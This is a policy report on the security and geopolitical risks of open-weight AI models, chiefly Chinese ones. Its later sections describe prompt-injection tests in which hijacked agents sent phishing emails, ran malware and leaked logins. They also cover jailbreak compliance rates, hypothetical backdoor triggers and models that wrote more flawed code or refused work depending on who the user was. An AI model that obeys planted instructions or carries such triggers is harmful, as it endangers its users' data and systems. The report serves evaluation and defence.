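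| One person carried out the attacks | A CrowdStrike executive | Police had not ruled out a group |
| People without special skills can now hack easily with AI | President Lee Jae Myung | An inference, since nobody had established the attacker's skills |
| The attacks are an early warning about Chinese open models | The House chairmen | An inference from press reports |

The last claim goes further than the evidence. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that ARTEX can also connect to closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude. The press accounts of CrowdStrike's findings do not say whether the attacker ran DeepSeek from downloaded weights or through DeepSeek's own API. If the attacker used the API, DeepSeek could have closed the account, as any closed developer could, and the breaches are better evidence about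 a cheap Chinese service than about open weights. Still, the attacker chose DeepSeek as the main model when closed ones were available, which suggests that it was cheaper or refused less.

### Other attacks and the British warning

Spies have combined models in similar ways. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (29 October 2026) describes an espionage campaign in which hackers used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets. The security company Deepwatch reports that suspected Chinese state hackers attacked Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan using DeepSeek V4 Pro to plan the work and Claude Code to carry out commands.

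A more direct sign of downloaded models comes from Genians, a South Korean security company, which found indications that the North Korean group Kimsuky had experimented with models on its own machines. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could detect or cut off such use. But Genians describes experiments with various AI tools, and these are weak evidence that local models made any attack succeed.

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack. It thought good security practice would have prevented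 nearly all of those it had seen.

Without open models, some of these attackers would presumably turn to resold access, which costs more and which the developer can cut off. Open models therefore probably add to the number and persistence of ordinary attacks. None of these incidents shows an open model enabling an attack that was impossible before, but the first open models said to build complete exploits had come out only weeks before the bank breaches began.

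### Biological risk

In an earlier report on AI trends, AISI found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why experiments had failed. The same report put open models four to eight months behind closed ones in general. If that lag holds in biology, which the cyber tests can't show, today's open models have those abilities too.

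CAISI's general science scores make it more plausible that open models could help with biological misuse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, compared with 90.9% for Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. On FrontierScience, a harder test in the same subjects, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and the three closed models scored between 79% and 83%. These gaps are much smaller than the ones in exploit building, but neither test is about weapons.

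CAISI also asked the models sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct. Closed models scored at least as well on science, so these results suggest that open models add to the risk of biological misuse mainly by answering more sensitive questions.

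It is hard to say how much an open model would help someone make a biological weapon. Published research already contains a lot of the information, and growing a pathogen takes materials, equipment and practical skill that a chatbot can only partly replace. Researchers could measure what an open model adds by giving beginners the same harmless laboratory work and letting some use the open model, some a closed model with its filters on, and others only the internet. The AISI and CAISI results don't measure this because they come from tests of the models themselves. Governments can roughly track the danger from cyber-capable models through hacking incidents, but the first clear evidence of biological misuse could be an outbreak.

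### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* credits open models with helping Hugging Face fend off OpenAI's agents in July. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) cites tests by the security companies Semgrep and Graphistry in which GLM-5.2 was competitive on some tasks that involved finding flaws and investigating incidents. eWeek found no support for claims that the model matched Anthropic's Mythos models at building exploits.

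In the summer of 2026, GLM-5.2's mix of skills favoured defenders. It was fairly good at finding software flaws but poor at building exploits for them. An attacker needs a working exploit, while a software company can fix a flaw without one. If the September finding about GLM-5.2's successor is right, defenders have lost much of this advantage.

Some defenders, such as South Korea's banks, need the weights themselves. Network separation rules limit the banks' use of outside AI services, and regulators have been discussing exceptions for security work since June. A bank could probably run a downloaded model inside its own network without waiting for an exception. After the breaches, the head of the Financial Services Commission told parliament that banks had no choice but to use AI to defend against AI attacks.

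The lag also gives defenders some time. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which could look for flaws in their own systems before an open model with similar abilities appeared. On AISI's figures, that head start lasts four to seven months. A large software company can find and fix many flaws in that time, but a hospital or a small bank may take longer just to install the fixes.

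## What open models give to armed forces

The oldest argument for controlling model weights is that a rival's armed forces can use them. Chinese military researchers were adapting Meta's Llama by 2024, and Chinese military units have since asked suppliers for DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models. But nearly all the public evidence comes from research papers and purchase notices, which show what the military has tried or wanted but not what it uses. Controlling American weights would do little to limit the Chinese military at present, because the strongest open models are Chinese.

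### Why armed forces want the weights

Armed forces keep much of their classified data on networks with no internet connection, where a model that runs only on a company's servers is useless. If they have a model's weights, they can run and adapt it on those networks without depending on its supplier. They can also put a small model on a drone, where it can still run if the drone loses its radio link in combat.

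*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, an August 2024 CSIS brief, adds that open weights would let the Pentagon have several companies compete to maintain a model instead of depending on its original developer. A model in a military system may need retraining as conditions change. The US Army already applies this reasoning to hardware. In choosing a new assault aircraft, a programme worth nearly $70 billion, it rejected a bid $3.6 billion lower than the winner's because the bidder did not fully meet its requirements for open design. The winner gave the Army full access to the technical data needed for maintenance. CSIS called its evidence on AI preliminary and urged the Pentagon to record where it uses open models.

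A dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 gave the Pentagon another reason to worry about suppliers. In February the government designated the company a supply-chain risk and excluded it from government contracts, and in March Anthropic challenged the designation in court. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, the administration did not want private companies' usage policies to determine how it could use AI for national security. The paper argues that a government has more control over a model whose weights it holds, because no supplier can withdraw it. Allied forces have to worry about the U.S. government as well as the supplier, since the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic covered foreign users in every country.

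An army could get most of these benefits by buying a private copy of a closed model, but CSIS doubts that closed developers would let competing contractors modify their weights.

### Llama in Chinese military research

*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) collects Chinese papers on military uses of Llama. The best known describes ChatBIT, which researchers at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences built by fine-tuning a 13-billion-weight version of Llama. They wanted it to answer military questions and analyse intelligence from public sources.

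ChatBIT scored higher than Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama, on BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures that mainly track how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer. A high score therefore does not show that an officer could rely on the model's analysis. The researchers did not say whether ChatBIT had entered service, according to a Reuters report carried by Daily Maverick (2024).

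Some of the other work was closer to combat, but all of it was simulated. Researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air battles and raised the score for their jamming strategy by about 25% to 31%. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO studied how Llama could direct computer-generated troops in exercises.

Llama's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not enforce that against someone in China who had a copy of the model, so the Chinese military was free to experiment with it. Cheung called such terms "paper tigers". The licence did restrict American military contractors who obeyed it, but within days of the ChatBIT reports, Fortune (2024) wrote that Meta was now letting them use Llama.

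### Chinese models on military networks

Later evidence concerns Chinese models. The House committees' November 2026 report cites Chinese military purchasing records, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes in some detail.

| Date | What the military wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models to run and adapt on an office network | Z.ai's GLM |
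| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Models for writing software and building agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July 2026 | A model for a cyber range, where staff practise attacks and defence | DeepSeek |

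A purchase notice is better evidence of demand than a research paper, because it means a military office has decided to look for a supplier. It doesn't show that anyone delivered the system or that soldiers use it, and the May document was only a request for comments. The cyber-range notice, for a model that could support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", is the most worrying of the five, but the committees cited no case of the military using DeepSeek in a real operation.

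The October 2024 notice came shortly before the reports about ChatBIT, so at least one Chinese military office already wanted a Chinese model while Americans were worrying about Llama. Z.ai did not start publishing its leading models until July 2025, and the office may have been seeking a private copy.

An annex to the House report describes several visits to Z.ai's Beijing headquarters, most recently in August 2026, by people associated with the 1st Bureau of the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. The committees understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Z.ai, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

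The visits are consistent with joint work on hacking tools, but also with an ordinary sale, since the military had been looking to buy GLM for two years. Either way, they are better evidence about Z.ai than about open weights. A bureau with direct access to the company might get unpublished models and help from its engineers, and would keep both even if Z.ai stopped publishing its weights.

### What the military takes from closed American models

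Chinese military researchers have also benefited from American models without having their weights. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. The review found that researchers linked to the military widely used distillation to make small models they could run locally.

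Researchers in Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries and ran it entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for a model that sorts social media posts. Anthropic says it does not sell access in China.

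Two other papers in the review describe models with more direct combat uses. The National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could navigate and help choose targets without communications. The Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations at sea. But AsiaOne does not say that either team distilled an American model, and developers often distill their own large models into smaller ones.

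These are also mostly research projects, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku are old models. Still, the projects show that a foreign military can obtain a model's abilities even when the weights are closed. To prevent this, American developers would have to stop the distillation.

### Selling intelligence on American forces

Chinese companies advertised AI-assisted intelligence on American forces during the 2026 war in Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026) describes two of them, MizarVision and Jing'an Technology, both based in Hangzhou. MizarVision combines satellite images with the signals that aircraft and ships broadcast. Before the American attack on Iran, posts using its images listed the number of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar and the movements of two American aircraft carriers. The company holds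 a certificate that firms need to supply the Chinese military.

The companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Jing'an posted what it called a recording of two American stealth bombers talking to each other, then deleted it. American officials doubt that such firms can break into those communications. MizarVision says it tracked the American build-up "months in advance" of the capture of Venezuela's president, but analysts say the operation caught Beijing off guard. American officials and experts disagree about whether the companies' products are a real threat.

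Neither company is known to use an open-weight language model for this work. Spotting aircraft in a photograph requires an image model, and the customer is paying largely for the photographs. The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Iran obtained such images before a strike that killed three American service members. The images alone could have helped Iran choose targets.

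The clearest link to published weights is a family of image models from Chang Guang, the company that operates China's Jilin-1 satellites. *CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, with 2.1 billion weights in total, that can recognise objects and detect changes between pictures. Yi, Cheng and colleagues trained them on 15 million satellite images and promised to publish the weights. *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Chang Guang later sold Iran a satellite, which Iran used to target American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. But *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (The Defiant, 2026) says the available records do not establish that Iran used the models.

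Even if Iran did use it, a control on American weights would not have stopped Chang Guang, which trained its own model. The company's American inputs were 16 Nvidia A800 chips and part of a training method from DINOv2, an image model that Meta had published with an explanation of how it worked. Training took 150 days and used 57,600 hours of chip time, about 2% of the chip time DeepSeek reported for V3. Chip controls designed to slow the development of the largest language models are unlikely to prevent a project that small.

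### Chinese models in American defence work

American officials also worry that Chinese models will end up in their own forces' equipment. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China compare the models with drones from the Chinese company DJI, which federal agencies and police departments had widely adopted before Washington restricted new foreign-made drones in December 2025. The committees' chairmen want to extend existing federal restrictions on DeepSeek to other Chinese models and keep them out of federal contract work. They also want a standard that would let buyers identify the model inside a product sold under another name.

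A defence contractor could use a Chinese model without knowing it. For example, an engineer who writes code with Cursor's Composer 2 may be relying on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Other engineers can read and test that code before it goes into a weapon. But if the contractor builds the model itself into the weapon, they would have to check billions of model weights that they can't reliably interpret.

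Open-source software is already common in military equipment. CSIS notes that Navy warships and missile-warning satellites run on systems derived from Linux, whose code anyone can inspect. The Pentagon therefore has long experience with outside components, but its methods for reviewing code do not work well on model weights. The House committees' evidence from companies shows how Chinese models spread through ordinary businesses, but it does not show that one has reached an American weapon.

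### What a control on American weights would deny

Stopping American companies from publishing weights would currently deny the Chinese military very little, because Chinese developers can supply nearly everything it would lose. A Chinese unit that lost access to Amazon's Ergo could use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months more advanced on Raschka's measure, and could ask its developer, Moonshot, for help.

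An American open model might still be better at a particular job, such as running on a small device. But the purchase notices suggest that the military is content with Chinese models for office work, software, medicine and cyber training. The armed forces of Iran, Russia and North Korea can download those models too, so American export controls would do little to restrict those forces while Chinese companies keep publishing their models.

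The argument was stronger in 2023, when Llama was the leading open model and Chinese laboratories were building on it. Llama may have helped the Chinese military more by giving those laboratories a start than by serving as the basis for ChatBIT, but a control imposed now could not undo that help.

The best closed American models are the ones China's military cannot get at home. Protecting their weights from theft and their outputs from distillation would therefore deny it more access than restricting Ergo or Muse Spark Open would.

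This would change if Chinese developers fell well behind. Suppose their best models were 18 months behind the leading closed models, while American open models were six months behind. The Chinese military could then use each American release to gain abilities a year earlier than it otherwise would, without the cost of training. The extra year would matter most in hacking, because a cyber unit can start using a downloaded model within days, and less for missiles or aircraft, which take years to design and test.

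American forces could still buy private copies under such a control, but allied forces would need the US government's permission or a different supplier. The case for that control also depends partly on how well the chip controls work. If the chip controls slow Chinese developers enough for American open models to take the lead, those models will become more useful to the Chinese military than they are now.

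## What users of another country's models risk

A company or government that builds on a foreign model takes two main risks. The model may behave badly in ways the user does not notice, and the supplier or its government may gain power over the user. American tests have found political bias and security weaknesses in several Chinese models, but the results vary widely between models. Suppliers have little power over a user who already has a model's weights, but more over one who needs their next model, cloud or chips. Suppliers of closed American services have more immediate power, as Anthropic's customers discovered in June 2026.

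### How widely people use Chinese models

Nobody can count the users of open models, so researchers mostly count downloads from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the site's internal records of 2.2 billion downloads. Among models released in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%, which put China ahead for the first time. The comparison leaves out older models because automated software keeps downloading some that hardly anyone uses.

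Both shares look small because individuals and online groups with no clear nationality published the models behind another 57.6% of downloads. Many of those models are adapted from other developers' models. One group that repackages models to run more efficiently accounted for 16.4% of all downloads. In the study's ranking, a download of a Qwen model it repackaged counts toward the group's share rather than China's.

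Later counts show a wider Chinese lead. Hugging Face (2026) reported that Chinese models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) followed about 1,500 leading language models from November 2023 to March 2026. The Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and the American models had 723 million. Qwen alone had 942 million, about twice as many as Meta's Llama.

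The number of models derived from Qwen depends on which derivatives are counted. Luong put it at over 100,000 in March 2026, and Alibaba claimed over 300,000 in August, according to Fortune (2026). Lambert and Brand exclude derivatives that have five or fewer downloads or only change the file format. By this stricter count, 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 came from Qwen.

Alibaba also claimed more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months. That is about 500 million a month, over three times what Lambert and Brand counted for February. Growth may explain some of the difference, but Alibaba may also be counting more models or websites.

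Downloads are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, so a test program that fetches a small model every night can add 365 downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a model once to serve a million customers adds one. This favours small models, and those with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Among large models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, both American, did far better than was typical for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 did worse.

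Spending data have a different weakness, because a company that runs a downloaded model pays its developer nothing. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from the finance company Ramp on its customers that pay for AI. In July 2026, 6.1% of them paid a platform that hosts open models, up from 4.5% in January. Some of that money went to hosts of American open models. Anthropic had 43.5% of these businesses as customers and OpenAI had 39.7%, so closed American services still dominated.

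### What Airbnb and DoorDash run

Airbnb is one of the three companies in the House committees' investigation. It runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing and has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer.

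DoorDash told investigators that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, each with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000. That is a small sum for a company of DoorDash's size, and some of the 25 may be little more than experiments. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months, but it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. It could keep running the old model during those six months, so the replacement would require engineering work but would not interrupt service.

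Other businesses have built Chinese models into products they sell. Nolan reports that Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen to review documents, a task it had previously given to Claude, and that the legal technology company Harvey built a model on Kimi K3. Both companies disclosed this, but the public learned that Anysphere's Composer 2 was based on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer worked it out. Customers who do not know which model a product is built on cannot check whether the product has that model's known faults.

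Running the models in the United States largely keeps Airbnb's data out of China, but the company still has to worry about how the models behave.

### Political bias

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, measured political bias in three DeepSeek models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. iHLS reports that the test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, and concludes that DeepSeek's answers consistently reflected the Party's views.

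TechRepublic reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers to one set of questions, so "consistently" is too strong a word. Repeating such claims would be a serious fault in a history tutor or a news service, especially one for Chinese speakers, but would rarely matter to an Airbnb guest asking for a refund. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 did not include a political test, so these figures may not describe newer models.

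Some Chinese models also refuse work that touches on Chinese politics. *What's in America's Code?*, a study by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, describes 20 programming requests on behalf of US agencies and related groups. Most came in pairs that differed mainly in the country involved. One pair was for tools to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and Cozy Bear, a Russian one. Booz Allen wrote that every Chinese model refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian one "in all cases".

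The study's chart contradicts this, since no model in it refused more than 80% of the China-related requests on average. The text also extends the pattern to all five developers tested, although one of them, Anthropic, is American. The general finding is still believable because some models wrote out their reasoning. When DeepSeek V4-Pro was asked to write code for an organisation linked to the religious movement Falun Gong, it wrote that China had banned the movement and decided to decline. An American agency would notice such a refusal and could use another model, but it could more easily miss a slanted summary.

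### Insecure code

Booz Allen (2026) also tested whether Chinese models write worse code for the US government. The researchers gave tasks such as building a login system to Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and to Claude Opus 4.6 for comparison. In one set of tests, they changed only the phrase identifying whom the model was working for, such as a US federal agency, a Uyghur human rights group or a football fan site. They then checked the code for security flaws.

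When the instructions mentioned a US federal agency, one Chinese model produced 130% more flaws, another 20% more and a third 5% more. Kimi and Claude showed no such increase. Standard security scanners often missed the flaws, but more thorough testing found them.

These percentages are less certain than they look. Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs but scored only 1,016 for flaws, a gap it attributes to refusals. With five models and 27 versions of the phrase, that averages fewer than eight scored runs per combination, although the researchers repeated key tests up to 15 times. They gave no margins of error for the increases. A 5% rise could easily be chance, though a 130% rise is harder to dismiss. Booz Allen also cites earlier CrowdStrike research that likewise found trigger words affecting average code quality.

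Neither result shows that a developer intended to sabotage American code. A developer that trains a model to avoid certain political subjects may accidentally make it worse at any task that mentions them. Whatever the cause, a company should test a model repeatedly with the instructions it will use, and test the model's code before relying on it. Airbnb's customer assistant presents less of this risk than a coding tool.

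### Malicious instructions

An attacker may be able to hijack an AI agent that reads a user's email by sending a message that tells it to hand over the user's passwords. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions like this as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

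GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using the most effective of 31 published attacks against each model. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. In a second test, CAISI had an automated system devise new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open models but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the instructions.

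Poor resistance to hijacking is therefore not a fixed property of Chinese models, and American models have the weakness too. In a public contest that CAISI describes, participants made more than 250,000 attempts and hijacked all 13 leading models at least once. Any company that gives an agent access to email should limit what it can do without a person's approval.

A downloaded model needs more attention from its user. The developer of a closed model can fix a weakness for every customer at once. A company that still runs R1-0528 has the weaknesses CAISI found in 2025, and must install a newer model or build its own protections to address them.

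### Hidden triggers

A deliberate backdoor would be harder to find than any of these faults. A developer could train a model to write sound code unless the input contains a particular phrase, in which case the model inserts a flaw the developer knows how to exploit. Testers cannot reliably find such behaviour by inspecting the weights, and they would have to guess the phrase or something close to it to trigger the behaviour.

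The CAISI and Booz Allen tests did not find a deliberate backdoor in a released Chinese model. This result offers only limited reassurance, because the tests measured known kinds of misbehaviour and did not search systematically for unknown triggers. Booz Allen's statement that the models "did not generate backdoors" refers to the code the models wrote, not to backdoors in their weights.

The closest example of a hidden trigger is the mention of a US federal agency, which led to more flaws in the code. It would be a badly designed backdoor, since it increased flaws only on average and used one of the first phrases an American tester would try. But it shows that a few words about the user can change a model's work without visible warning, so a well-designed backdoor could go unnoticed for a long time.

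The summary of the September 2026 advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI accuses six Chinese developers of distilling American models, not of planting backdoors. But the advisory also recommends that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the copied answers are worth less. If such answers went into the training of the next Qwen, Airbnb could inherit the resulting faults without either it or Alibaba knowing where they came from.

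### What a supplier can still withhold

Beijing cannot switch off the Qwen models on Airbnb's servers. Sharma (2026) accepts in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that downloading a model gives users real control over it, but argues that they can come to depend on what surrounds the model.

| Source of pressure | What a supplier could do | What limits the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Future versions | Stop publishing, or publish only weaker models | Users keep the old model and can move to a competitor's |
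| Licences | Attach stricter terms to new models | A permissive licence on an older model still lets its holders use it |
| Hosting | Raise prices or close an account | Other companies can host the weights if the licence allows it |
| Support | Withdraw engineers and training | Users can hire or train others |
| Hardware | Design models to run best on Chinese chips | For now, moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days |

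Sharma considers future versions the most important of these, because a country that cannot keep up will no longer be able to compete. Beijing's draft export rules would let officials withhold those versions. The harm would depend on what the model is used for. A bank defending itself against new hacking tools may need a better model within months, while a model that summarises support calls can do the same job for years. When Thomson Reuters announced its Qwen-based model, its chief technology officer similarly said that companies did not need ever larger models to get useful results.

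Developers can also use licences to make money. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to negotiate with Moonshot. By August 2026 the company was seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from hosting K3, according to a Reuters report that Nolan cites. The hosts could pass that cost on to their customers. This is ordinary commercial pressure, and Meta's Llama licence also had a restrictive commercial clause.

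Hardware could become a stronger source of dependence. In August 2025, DeepSeek released a model in a data format that it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. When it released its latest model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their products the same day. If engineers write more of their software for those chips, switching to American ones could take much longer than days.

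So far, some of the clearest pressure on users of Chinese models has come from the US government. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. That December, Congress ordered DeepSeek's models removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days. A user can therefore lose access to a good model because of a decision by its own government or an ally.

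### What Huawei's history does and does not predict

The House chairmen cite Huawei mainly as a warning against removing Chinese technology too late. Sharma concludes from the company's history that China gained its influence by being the supplier that countries had to return to. American officials feared that Huawei's equipment would let China listen in on networks or shut them down in a war, but Sharma finds no publicly confirmed case of a Huawei backdoor used for state espionage.

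Under the Digital Silk Road, China's programme for spreading its digital technology abroad, Chinese companies build networks and data centres in other countries, often with Chinese loans. An earlier deal in Ethiopia shows how such projects can create dependence. In 2006 the telecoms company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national network, without asking it to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded the work without competition and owed the money for over a decade. It eventually split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power.

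Chinese companies now offer AI in some of the same places. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model alongside it. It has also promised to train 300,000 Pakistanis and 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. Z.ai offers "sovereign AI agents" to governments in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. A country that gets its model, cloud, chips and training from one supplier could end up in much the same position as Ethiopia.

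The comparison fails for a country that takes only the weights. It can copy the file, keep it forever and run it on any supplier's machines, which it can't do with a mobile phone network. It takes on no debt, and replacing a model is much cheaper than replacing a network. The American programme to remove Chinese network equipment began with $1.9 billion in 2020, grew to nearly $5 billion and was still unfinished in September 2026. DoorDash's hardest model replacement would take an estimated six months.

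Sharma agrees that the dependence is currently shallow. A ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter can still choose its supplier, and developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models have deliberately used both American and Chinese ones. The dependence could deepen if a government's engineers know only Qwen and all its adapted models are built on it. Governments can track this by occasionally moving one real service to another model and recording how long it takes.

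### The risk of relying on closed American services

When CAISI published its DeepSeek results in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Nine months later, an order from Lutnick led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all its customers, who had no copies of the models' weights to run themselves.

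For many users, a closed American model may still be safer from day to day. The American models did better in CAISI's hijacking tests, and their developers can fix faults centrally. But users accept a small chance of losing the service overnight, for reasons that may have nothing to do with them. A Chinese developer's own API would carry the same risk, along with the model's weaknesses, and would send the user's data to China. A downloaded Chinese model keeps working, but its user has to test and protect it.

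Analysts expected the June cut-off to push users towards open models. In *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) quotes one who predicted that companies and governments would explore models from France, Canada and China. Z.ai's shares rose more than 30% on the next trading day, after the company released GLM-5.2 and criticised models that could be withdrawn at any moment.

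There is little evidence that many users then moved. Gordon notes that Chinese companies had the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, in the week of the order, but most of that use preceded the order, which came on a Friday. Lambert and Brand had already found that the Chinese share of open-model use on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to over 70% in the 14 months to January. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, since Longpre and colleagues found that its figures overrepresent models that have no API elsewhere.

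Ramp's figures do not show customers leaving Anthropic in large numbers either. Spending on hosts of open models rose between January and July, so some or all of the rise may have come before the order. Anthropic gained more business customers than any other company in July, the month it restored access. Japan responded to the cut-off by suggesting it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence, which would replace one closed American supplier with another.

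Price is a simpler explanation for much of the interest in Chinese models. In June DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. List prices can exaggerate the saving, because a weaker model may need more attempts. In CAISI's 2025 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini performed about as well as DeepSeek V3.1 and cost 35% less on average. To separate the effect of the cut-off from that of price, researchers would need monthly spending data for customers outside the United States, who have the most reason to fear another order.

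## Whether weights can be governed after publication

After a developer publishes a model, no government can control every copy, but it can still give orders to many of the businesses that handle it. Companies that host a Chinese model or build products on it have offices and bank accounts that American authorities can reach, so most would obey. Someone running a copy at home could ignore the rules with little risk of being caught. Several American laws could apply at points between the developer's upload and the user's computer, but each has gaps, and the First Amendment's protection of speech may limit some of these laws.

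### Blacklisting the developer

The government could start by restricting exports to the company that made the model. In January 2025, for example, BIS added Z.ai, a publisher of open models formerly called Zhipu, to the Entity List for helping to modernise the Chinese military with AI. BIS normally refuses licences for exports to the company.

Z.ai began publishing its leading models six months after the listing. *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026) reported that investors welcomed the June release of GLM-5.2, and that a subscription to the company's service cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans. In September the company completed about $5 billion of financing, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026). By late November it was selling programmers a subscription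 that included access to GLM-5.4, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

Americans can still download Z.ai's models, but using Z.ai's own servers is riskier because the company is on the Entity List. An American engineer who pastes unpublished design data into Z.ai's chatbot may be exporting technology to a listed company without a licence. If the engineer runs the downloaded model in an American data centre, Z.ai receives nothing. The listing therefore gives careful companies a reason to prefer Z.ai's open weights to its paid service.

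A listing can still hurt a developer by cutting it off from American suppliers. But the chip controls would have made it hard for Z.ai to buy the best American chips anyway.

### Sanctions and the exemption for information

Sanctions are broader because they can prohibit dealings in both directions. Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls: Safeguard or a Straitjacket?* that sanctions focus on the parties to a transaction, while Commerce's controls focus on the goods. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot's property, Americans could not pay the company or sign contracts with it, so large American hosts could not lawfully get the separate agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires of them. Similar sanctions on Z.ai would affect GLM-5.2 less, because its MIT licence already lets anyone host it without contacting the company.

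The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, sanctioned Chinese targets on 19 October 2026 under a 2022 law on trade-secret theft, according to its *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). Americans may have no transactions with one target, a Beijing venture capital fund, except to import goods, according to the entry reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry rejected the theft accusation and said Chinese AI companies had progressed through research and investment, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

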